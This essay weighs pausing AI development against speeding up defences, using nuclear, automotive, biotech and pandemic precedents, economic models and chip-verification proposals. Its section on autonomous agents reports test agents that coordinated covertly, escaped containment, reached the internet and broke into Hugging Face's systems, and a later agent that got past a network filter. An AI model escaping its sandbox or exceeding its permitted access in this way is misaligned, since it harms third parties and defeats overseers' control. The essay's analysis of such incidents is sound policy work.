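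This is the best objection to an AI version of the nonproliferation treaty, but it applies much more to finished models than to training new ones. Training still depends on advanced chips. One Taiwanese company makes most of them, using machines from one Dutch supplier. Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Control of chips is also imperfect. Hatz cites the point that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. AI Frontiers mentions large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and expects Chinese companies to learn to make their own.

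If copying is the main worry, restraint has to come before a model's release, and preferably before its training, because afterwards people can only defend themselves. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They conclude that governments should spend mainly on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. They call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, which a cheaper way to train models could remove. A few months can still be valuable, however. Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws in Firefox in less time than that.

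### Companies in charge

Governments built the bomb, but companies build AI. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable AI models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), an article on the security website War on the Rocks, compares an AI company head's decision to release a model with an American president's decision to order a nuclear launch, which the president can make alone. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, whereas Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic answer to investors.

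Companies also built cars and American nuclear power, and legislators regulated both, so private leadership is a poor reason to think that governments can't restrain AI. A government can inspect or fine a company on its own territory far more easily than Truman could inspect Stalin's laboratories. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) lists steamboats, mining and meatpacking among the industries where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation held them responsible for the consequences.

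Private companies lead AI development, which makes it risky to rely on goodwill, so Gibbons wants rules that bind every developer. Such rules could require either restraint or defensive work. They would also have to start domestically, and in the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) say they think the more urgent work on AI is domestic.

### No Hiroshima

Several scholars in Hatz's review argue that the bombing of Hiroshima gave the world a shared view of the danger, and that AI has had no comparable event. A *Foreign Affairs* analysis made the same argument in 2026. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian news report on the analysis, says that the year's incidents with AI models alarmed Washington but caused no large-scale harm and were remote from most people's lives. According to the analysis, these incidents are unlikely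 to produce lasting political pressure.

AI has had no disaster like Hiroshima, but even Hiroshima didn't bring quick agreement on controls. People agreed that the bomb was terrible, but not on what to do about it. The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed within a year and a half of the bombing, and the nonproliferation treaty took effect 25 years after it. Biologists, however, halted their riskiest recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 without a disaster to prompt them.

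Vermeer attributes the biologists' success to their small number and their agreement on a narrow technical risk. He contrasts this with the editing of human embryos, which changes DNA that people pass on to their children. Scientists called for a halt in 2015, but in 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the first babies from edited embryos. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison. When scientists called for a worldwide moratorium in 2019, other leading researchers opposed it. By then the dispute was about ethics as well as safety, and more people and companies had a stake in it.

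AI is closer to embryo editing than to the experiments of 1974, because many people and companies are involved and they disagree about the danger. Vermeer concludes that a moratorium on AI is unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risks, though an incident that frightened the public could change that. His argument is about whether people will accept a pause, not whether they need one. Defence also depends on cooperation. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires many agencies and owners to act together, and that the American government is bad at organising this.

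### Does AI change faster than the law?

Car registrations in the United States took 29 years to grow nearly 2,900 times, from 8,000 to about 23 million in 1929. Congress passed the first general vehicle safety act 37 years later, in 1966. The computation used to train the largest AI models, which is one measure of progress in AI, has grown by four or five times a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it grows nearly 2,900 times in five to six years.

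Computation is an input, and ten times as much of it doesn't make a model ten times as capable. But abilities have also improved quickly. The number of flaws that Mozilla fixed with Claude's help rose more than tenfold within two versions of Firefox, which gets a new version about once a month. This example covers only one skill and one program, but the rise was extremely fast by the standards of car safety.

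Legislators can act quickly. Vermeer mentions the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave a government commission ownership of all bomb material in the United States a year after Hiroshima. The law on AI agents is less complete. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* suggests that American state laws may be ill-equipped for an event like the July attack on Hugging Face, and that the European duty to report such incidents has important limits. It warns of underreporting and cites two other incidents from May and June 2026 that came to light only later.

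Narayanan and Kapoor think that people who compare the pace of lawmaking with the pace of invention should look at the pace of adoption instead. Their 2025 essay distinguishes between inventing new methods, building products with them, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. They think both benefits and harms come mainly from use, which spreads slowly. Electricity did little for factory productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Some 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because companies couldn't let the cars learn from mistakes that would cause crashes.

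This is a good argument about job losses, faulty medical software and other harms from ordinary use. If it is right, governments have time to regulate those uses one by one, without a pause. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts the argument for the economy but not for safety. He thinks AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee.

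In their reply to him, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can do harm without waiting for an organisation to change its habits. They say their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. Their 2025 essay also left out military AI. Adoption therefore sets the pace of some harms but not of deliberate attacks, so the speed of AI is a reason to build defences against such attacks sooner. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion. It accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this puts AI in the same class as earlier technologies, and it opposes any slowing of defensive work.

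### Agents that act on their own

Unlike cars and enriched uranium, AI agents can try to escape containment on their own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to stay inside a sealed test environment. According to Gibbons in War on the Rocks, they coordinated through an unauthorised message board, reached the internet and broke into the company's systems for information that would help them finish their task. Digi24 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed cases of models leaving a test environment and reaching the internet without permission, so one team's carelessness can't fully explain the problem.

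The July attack is good evidence that agents pursuing an assigned task will sometimes do things their developers never intended. The agents were trying to complete the test that people had set them, so the attack is not evidence that they had aims of their own. Weak containment also contributed to the attack.

Gibbons compares these failures with "surety", the Pentagon's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control, and rightly judges that surety is much easier for weapons than for AI models. Guards have to protect a warhead from thieves and accidents, but an AI model might also act to get around its own safeguards. Engineered bacteria are a closer match than warheads because they can multiply after an escape, which is why the biologists at Asilomar chose weakened strains, but bacteria don't deliberately look for weaknesses in their containment.

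In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected ordinary engineering to keep AI under control, for example by giving each program only the access it needs and shutting it down automatically when it crosses a limit. OpenAI added safeguards of this kind after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, yet on 20 September another of its agents got past a network filter and reached the internet. The methods may still be useful, since engineers could repair the gap that agent used. But the July attack happened while OpenAI was still testing the agents, which counts against the claim that harm comes mainly from products in use. Rules that apply only when a company sells a model would come too late to prevent such harm. The agents' autonomy therefore strengthens the case for restraint during development, at least until developers can reliably contain them.

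### Failures that allow no second attempt

Engineers made cars and reactors safer by studying what had gone wrong. Many people who want a pause fear that an AI failure could leave nobody able to learn from it. In 2023, leading AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If AI could fail this badly, it differs fundamentally from cars and nuclear power but resembles nuclear weapons, since the world might not recover from a full-scale nuclear war.

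Vermeer objects that scenarios of an AI catastrophe lack the detail of nuclear war scenarios, where analysts could describe how many weapons each side would fire and what would follow. None of the 2026 incidents came anywhere near an AI catastrophe. So nobody has shown that one is likely.

A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. If the chance of a disaster is *p* in any year, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is:

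chance of no disaster = (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the risk of nuclear war has been 1 per cent a year since 1945, the world had a 44 per cent chance of avoiding one for 81 years. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance was 92 per cent. The absence of nuclear war is consistent with either figure, so we can't infer from it whether the danger was small or people were lucky. We can infer even less from the record of highly capable AI agents, which is only a few years long.

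If the chance of an irreversible failure is more than tiny, it favours restraint more strongly than any other difference in the table. Faster defence would help only if it were ready in time and worked at the first attempt.

### Can a comparison help without being close?

Hatz accepts most of these differences but thinks the critics draw the wrong conclusion from them. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. The 43 she found cover early attempts to control fission, military strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. She argues that they use the comparison in several ways that don't require AI to be much like the bomb.

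Comparisons with other technologies can supply useful concepts. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined theories of arms races and patent races, and found that investment in safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Nuclear history also provides warnings. Boudreaux and colleagues infer from the Baruch Plan that rivals won't see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The nuclear comparison also makes bold proposals easier to discuss. American officials once seriously considered handing the bomb to an international authority, so a proposal to do something similar with AI chips doesn't sound absurd.

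Her reply works for concepts and proposals. Anyone who uses the theory of arms races to describe AI companies can check the description against those companies, so it doesn't matter much how closely they resemble the superpowers. A proposal only has to be worth considering. Her reply works less well for warnings, because "this failed before, so it will fail again" is as much a forecast as "this worked before, so it will work again". The warning from the Baruch Plan is sound only if China would react to an American lead in AI roughly as Stalin reacted to the American bomb. Even the popular lesson that a nuclear-style inspectorate can't work for software depends on a claim about why inspections worked for uranium.

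Hatz's argument therefore can't justify predicting that an AI treaty will hold, or collapse, because a nuclear treaty did. That prediction requires AI to share whatever caused the nuclear treaty's outcome. Her choice of works may also make the comparison look more useful than it is. She left out works that discuss the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, and people who think it is worthless have little reason to write a long study of nuclear history.

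### It depends on what AI becomes

Vermeer examined nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, but doesn't choose one as the comparison for AI. He argues that the best model depends on how AI turns out.

- If AI is very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical things that governments can monitor, they should borrow from nuclear controls.
- If it poses little danger, they can leave most of the rules to the people who build it, as they did with the Internet.
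- If it is dangerous but cheap to develop, they should work with researchers and companies on shared rules, as biologists did with genetic engineering. He warns against repeating the export controls on encryption, which set national security against the economy.

This is better than arguing over whether AI is like the bomb, because it replaces a question about history with questions about AI that people can investigate. In 2026, AI partly fits two of his scenarios. Training a leading model is expensive and needs chips, as in the nuclear scenario. But models almost as good become widely available within months, which is closer to the genetic engineering scenario. On his reasoning, governments could control chips to influence who trains the newest models, but would still have to prepare for older ones to spread.

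The approach depends on judging correctly what AI is like, and people have misjudged technologies while writing the rules for them. Vermeer himself notes that the Internet's designers largely failed to foresee its dangers to human safety and national security. He classifies genetic engineering at the time of the Asilomar conference as having no dual use, although the Soviet Union was then setting up its secret biological weapons programme.

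### Choosing the case that fits

Advocates can choose from many analogies for AI; Klyman and Piliero cite Cambridge researchers who suggest 55. According to Digi24, Amodei tells his staff to read *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* and has compared himself to Leo Szilard. The nuclear comparison is a natural choice for someone worried about catastrophe, but it also flatters people who build AI by making their product seem powerful enough to change the world.

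Opponents of a pause can use the same history. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* (2026) argues that the nonproliferation treaty failed, because there were five recognised nuclear states when it took effect and four more countries have acquired the bomb since. But nine is far fewer than the 25 that Kennedy feared, so the treaty could also be called a success. The count of four is also doubtful, since historians generally think that Israel had a bomb by 1967, before the treaty existed.

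Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, accuses campaigners for an AI pause of picking a bad model. In the early 1980s the freeze movement asked both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. The columnist Charles Krauthammer called this "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". In 1987 the superpowers agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles. Admirers of the movement say it pushed President Reagan to negotiate, while admirers of Reagan say his military build-up forced the Soviet Union to make concessions. It is hard to tell which explanation is right, because we can't observe what would have happened without the movement or without the build-up.

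Even a fair-minded person would have too few cases to compare. If each of the eight features in the table were a simple yes or no, they could combine in 256 ways, but people regularly compare AI with perhaps a dozen past technologies. None of these matches AI on every feature. When two of them had different outcomes, they usually also differed in several features, so it is hard to tell which feature was responsible. The scholars in Hatz's review acknowledge similar limits, including that the control of nuclear weapons is a single case.

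It helps to decide which features matter before looking for cases, and to include cases that count against the expected answer. Heninger searched in roughly this way for sudden jumps after an interruption. Someone looking only for examples of a jump could have cited the land speed record and never mentioned the hundreds of graphs that showed no jump.

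## Do the cases support a pause, faster defence or both?

The choice between pausing AI and speeding up defences depends largely on timing. Suppose that, without either measure, a harmful ability would become widely available in year *A* and an adequate defence would be in place in year *D*. People would then be exposed for *D* − *A* years.

A pause of *T* years delays the harm by *cT*. If every developer stops, *c* is 1, and if most carry on, it is close to 0. The pause also delays the defence by *sT*, because defenders use some of the same AI models and chips. Extra money and staff bring the defence forward by *g* years. This gives:

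exposure gap = max(0, (*D* − *A*) − (*c* − *s*)*T* − *g*)

The "max" keeps the gap from falling below zero. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration, on the assumption that the defence would arrive three years after the harm, that a two-year pause delays the defence by a quarter of the pause's length (*s* = 0.25), and that extra investment saves one year.

| Policy | Calculation | Exposure gap |
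|---|---|---|
| No action | 3 | 3 years |
| Pause by every developer (*c* = 1) | 3 − 0.75 × 2 | 1.5 years |
| Faster defence alone | 3 − 1 | 2 years |
| Both | 3 − 0.75 × 2 − 1 | 0.5 years |
| Pause by one developer (*c* = 0.1) | 3 + 0.15 × 2 | 3.3 years |

The pause by one developer makes things worse because it delays the defence by six months and the harm by only about ten weeks. A pause shortens the gap only if *c* is larger than *s*. If *c* is smaller, a longer pause widens the gap further. Faster defence shortens the gap whatever rivals do, but in this example it isn't enough to close it. A shared pause would have to last four years to close the gap without the extra investment, or two years and eight months with it.

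Both *c* and *s* depend on the danger. If criminals could misuse any company's model, one company's pause hardly delays the harm, but OpenAI can pause alone and still delay another escape by its own agents. The value of *s* can even be negative, as it may have been when developers paused in 2026 and put their engineers to work on safeguards.

*D* has to be the date when people are protected. The hospitals that WannaCry hit were still unprotected after Microsoft released its patch.

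### Where the historical cases fit

| Case | Harm and defence | Effect of a pause | Effect of faster defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car crashes | Mass driving by the 1920s, three-point belt in 1959, belt laws from 1984 | Would have kept deadlier cars on the road | Could have brought belts decades sooner |
| Leaded petrol | On sale from 1923, new cars needed unleaded from 1975 | Seven months, about 1 per cent of the gap | Earlier studies of children might have ended it sooner |
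| Recombinant DNA | No known disaster, safety rules by 1976 | Gave scientists time to write the rules | The rules were the defence |
| Covid-19 | Pandemic in early 2020, vaccine that December | None, because nobody can pause a virus | About three years faster than the previous record |
| Nuclear weapons | Used in 1945, still no adequate defence | Stopped tests for 34 months | Gave both sides a reason to add warheads |
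| Mirror bacteria | Neither exists yet | Works for as long as scientists hold back | Probably little |

Faster defence did the most good where a remedy existed or nearly did, and a pause did the most good where scientists used the time to write rules. The formula doesn't help with nuclear weapons or mirror bacteria, because if no defence is coming, *D* is infinite, and so is the gap after any temporary pause. Such a pause still gives people some extra years without the harm, but lasting safety requires permanent restraint, deterrence, or restricting the technology to a few holders. Scientists can give up mirror bacteria permanently without losing much, whereas AI companies would lose their main business if they gave up AI.

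The cases therefore support both a pause and faster defence, but for different dangers. Most software flaws have a fix, so the priority should be getting it installed. A pause makes more sense for an ability that nobody knows how to defend against, such as designing a new pathogen, and it could be limited to that ability.

### When the harm is irreversible

The length of the gap matters much less if an attack could kill everyone on its first day. Then the important thing is how much a delay reduces the chance of that ever happening. The break-even rule is:

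delay pays if (reduction in the chance of catastrophe) > (benefits forgone) / (loss in a catastrophe)

Suppose better AI would save a million lives a year, and a catastrophe could kill all 8 billion people. A two-year delay would mean 2 million deaths that AI could have prevented, which is 0.025 per cent of 8 billion, or one in 4,000. The delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.025 percentage points.

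The benefits could be much larger. Amodei wrote in September that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If a technology could prevent half of those deaths and a pause delayed it by two years, 60 million more people would die, and the break-even figure would be 0.75 percentage points. Many advocates of a pause think the risk of extinction is well over ten times that.

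But the rule depends on how much a pause would reduce the risk, not on how large the risk is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20 per cent may think that a two-year pause would lower it to 15 per cent, to 19.9 per cent, or not at all. A pause could also raise the risk, by letting a less careful developer take the lead or by letting computing power accumulate, so that AI capabilities jump suddenly when the pause ends.

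Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a pause lowers the risk by half a percentage point, and a 40 per cent chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. On average the risk falls by 0.1 points, four times the first break-even figure. If the probabilities are reversed, the risk rises by 0.1 points, equivalent to 8 million deaths. Two reasonable people could easily disagree by that much about how China would respond, and they would reach opposite conclusions about the pause however carefully they counted the lives AI could save.

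### What economists recommend

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, examines how fast a promising but risky technology should spread. In their model, firms in many sectors can adopt a technology that makes them more productive but may be open to large-scale misuse. People learn more about this risk over time, but a sector that has adopted the technology may be unable to give it up. Under these assumptions, adoption should start slowly and speed up as the danger looks smaller. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that promises faster growth should spread more slowly.

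Their result supports a gradual rollout more than a pause in training, and it depends on people learning simply by waiting. People also learn by using a technology, as engineers did with cars. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that economists who assume this kind of learning generally favour faster adoption.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both. In their model, wider use of a technology and waiting both give information, but wider use can't be undone and waiting postpones the benefits. They recommend a cap on how far a firm may scale up at each date, which the regulator raises as reassuring evidence arrives. They prove that this cap gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or how little it cares about harm to others. Roughly, if a firm that cares less about the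 harm than everyone else still chooses to go slower than the limit, its caution benefits society too.

A side effect may take time to appear. With leaded petrol, a regulator could have raised the limit several times before any harm became apparent.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, weighs growth directly against extinction in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his main example, AI raises living standards by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. If *v* is the value people place on a year of life, measured in years of consumption, they should stop using AI when:

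1% × *v* = 10%

Jones starts from *v* = 6, which makes the yearly risk only as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption, so people should carry on. But *v* rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra consumption adds less to their happiness. They should stop when *v* reaches 10. How soon this happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. Under one common assumption it takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. Under another common assumption, they should stop after about four and a half years, having run a risk of about 4 per cent.

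The result changes again if AI also makes people live longer. People then accept much more risk, because they are risking their lives in return for longer ones. So people who agree on the risk and the growth rate can still disagree about when to stop. Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), offers an argument for faster defence. His precedent is Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of national income to avoid a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. He concluded that spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year on making AI safer could be justified, even without counting future generations.

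Gan more directly compares slowing down to doing extra safety research. In his scenario, a company working at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts, with a 75 per cent chance of losing control of the AI. Some of the danger builds up every month that a risky model is in use, so slowing down adds to that danger, but it also gives safety researchers more time before AI reaches each new level of ability.

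The company can free computing power for safety research by serving its customers less or by developing new models more slowly. If it takes the computing power from customers and does most of the extra safety work early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent without delaying any new model. Allowing slower development as well lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point. Gan says these figures come from assumptions about the risk and aren't forecasts. But they suggest that the safety work done during a slowdown may matter far more than the slowdown itself.

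Gan also finds that slowing development is cheaper than taking computing power from customers when research uses more than about 64 per cent of a company's computing power. According to one leading developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. For a company like that, taking computing power from the development of new models would be cheaper.

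### Amodei's plan for the extra time

Amodei thinks pausing AI in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He compares such research to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. In the formula, *s* would have been close to 1 because safety researchers also had to wait for better models. He says today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them now. He believes an extra year or two spent on aligning AI could greatly reduce the danger.

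His September plan has three steps:

1. Developers give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check how a company trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

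In November he added an outline for American legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI can build its own successors. He doesn't want China to gain from his proposals. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop Chinese companies from copying American models.

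His precedent for the evaluators is banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. The precedent is mixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, who had found many of the problems but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough. Evaluators inside an AI company would need someone with the power to act on their reports.

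Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, wants governments to have that power. In The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*, she welcomes a slowdown but suspects that the industry wants to write its own rules before legislators do. She thinks a pause would arouse less suspicion if government called it, and that government should use the time to hire people who can assess the models. An American executive order already asks companies to give officials access for up to 30 days before wider release, but officials can't do much with that access if they lack the expertise.

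### An emergency brake

In *d/acc*, Buterin proposes that governments prepare for a pause but not start one yet. They would develop the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years, and use it if AI showed signs of becoming catastrophically dangerous.

Manufacturers would put a small security chip in industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer devices. To keep working, the hardware would need digital signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would be the same for every machine, so the three bodies couldn't quietly exempt one country's army. Developers would hardly notice the system until an emergency.

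But it would also stop most of today's models, including those defenders use to find software flaws, which could make *s* quite large. If hardware needs all three signatures, any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, or threaten to do so.

Buterin calls the brake a temporary stopgap because he expects a task that needs a supercomputer today to run on a laptop in about five years. He still thinks the time would be very valuable, since a year of wartime effort can be worth a hundred years of complacency. He is therefore counting on the emergency to make *g* in the formula large. Past emergencies suggest a much smaller gain. Even the Covid-19 vaccines arrived only a little over four times as fast as the previous record.

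### Chips that cannot train new models

In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a much longer pause, of about ten years. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained it in an interview with Nautilus, a science magazine. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train leading AI models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but lack some operations that training needs. The old chips would stay under supervision until their owners replaced them.

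The proposal relies on a chokepoint, as nuclear controls do. ASML, the Dutch supplier of the most advanced chipmaking machines, depends on mirrors from one German firm. In a Mint article about the plan, *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen write that each machine travels in containers spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so a smuggler would struggle to hide one.

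Training is also hard to hide at present. According to Fithian, OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train Astra, and China as a whole has less hardware than OpenAI. Anyone secretly breaking a pause would have to pretend for months that a huge data centre was doing something else.

Detection could become harder as training gets more efficient. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model of a given ability had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, the number of chips needed for a model like Astra would fall from 100,000 to about three in ten years. Progress would be slower if researchers couldn't run large experiments. But even if the number halved only every two years, about 3,100 chips would be enough by the end of the pause. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that inspectors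 who review training on monitored chips can't prevent people from finding better methods in a secret data centre.

The researchers recognise that the length of the pause depends on gains in efficiency. They also suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves" where some training chips could remain. The pause would be less disruptive than Buterin's brake because hospitals and businesses could keep using approved models. But both the American and Chinese governments would need to want it, and Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part.

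### If no defence is good enough

Barnett and Scher are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a charity that has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they doubt that faster defence can work, mainly because some weapons, especially biological ones, seem much easier to build than to defend against. They expect developers to release very capable models openly, which would help terrorists build such weapons.

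They want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Under their plan, governments would eventually use it to halt development until researchers could show that it was safe to resume, which might take decades. They argue that people who think the risk is exaggerated could still support the off switch, because it would also help against terrorism and instability.

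The cheap reconstruction of horsepox only partly supports their premise, because nobody has to redesign air filters and ultraviolet lamps for each new virus. The case for a halt is stronger for AI that escapes human control. If such a system could outwit the people defending against it, the only dependable defence would be to make it safe before switching it on. That would take research, for which the length of the halt matters less than whether researchers can learn enough from existing models.

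Barnett and Scher acknowledge that their plan would be hard to carry out, would delay the benefits of AI and wouldn't be a complete strategy. They also see a moderate risk that it would lock in a bad political order, which is what worries Buterin about any powerful central authority.

### Would a pause help rivals?

Critics of a pause often assume that whoever stops will lose the lead. The Washington Free Beacon compares a slowdown to unilateral disarmament, based on the claim that American power, rather than the nonproliferation treaty, stopped the spread of nuclear weapons. Most allies went without the bomb because they trusted the United States to defend them, but no one can offer a similar guarantee against cyberattacks, which happen every day.

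American pressure was probably decisive in South Korea and Taiwan, so the premise is partly right. But these cases show that a strong country can hold back weaker ones, which supports chip controls. They don't show that a rival would overtake a leader who slows down. The nuclear test pause is better evidence for that fear, because the Soviet Union used it to prepare new tests.

How much China would gain from an American slowdown depends on how much of its progress comes from following American companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. A slowdown would give Chinese developers less to copy. The article concludes that limits on American computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not end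 it, and that holding finished models back for longer might even preserve it.

These figures give a rough value for *c* if all American companies paused for two years and China did not. If Chinese developers would otherwise have reached a dangerous ability six and a half months after the Americans, the pause delays the harm by about that long, so *c* is 6.5/24, or 0.27. If, without Americans to follow, they would take 13 and a half months, *c* is 0.56. In the invented example, the exposure gap falls from 3 years to about 2.96 in the first case and 2.4 in the second. A pause by all American companies is therefore more useful than a pause by one company, but much less useful than one that includes China.

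Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei wants to keep chips from China while asking for its cooperation, which gives the Chinese government some reason to suspect this. The Soviet Union had similar suspicions about the Baruch Plan.

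### Can anyone check?

Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that nuclear arms control offers a model for setting limits on AI and keeping rivals in contact, but not for enforcing a halt. Inspectors can visit a centrifuge plant, but AI depends on data, methods and talent spread around the world. He notes that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing advanced phone chips within a year of tighter American controls. He prefers rules that benefit each country even if its rivals break them, such as requiring a human decision before any use of lethal force.

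His objection is more convincing for small models than for the largest ones. Making some advanced chips for phones is far easier than making hundreds of thousands for a data centre, and Fithian says that China is still not close to having a complete supply chain of its own. Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that governments needn't wait for new monitoring technology either, because the United States and China could give auditors full access to the major AI companies. That would help them monitor known companies but not a secret military project. Each government would also have to let the other's auditors, or neutral ones, see some of its most valuable technology, and the Soviet Union refused something similar in 1946.

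Inspectors can miss some violations if they catch serious ones early enough for the other side to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies this test to a plan in which the United States and China pause in 2035 and resume in 2040. The pause holds only if a country can notice its rival's secret restart and catch up before the rival gains a decisive lead. The time needed to gain that lead may change during the pause, so terms that are safe in the first year could be unsafe by the fifth.

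The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. *AI breakout time: a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes similar controls for AI. International inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but inspections couldn't make either government stay in the agreement. The United States left in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits the following year, and by 2024 American officials estimated that Iran needed one or two weeks to get enough material for a bomb.
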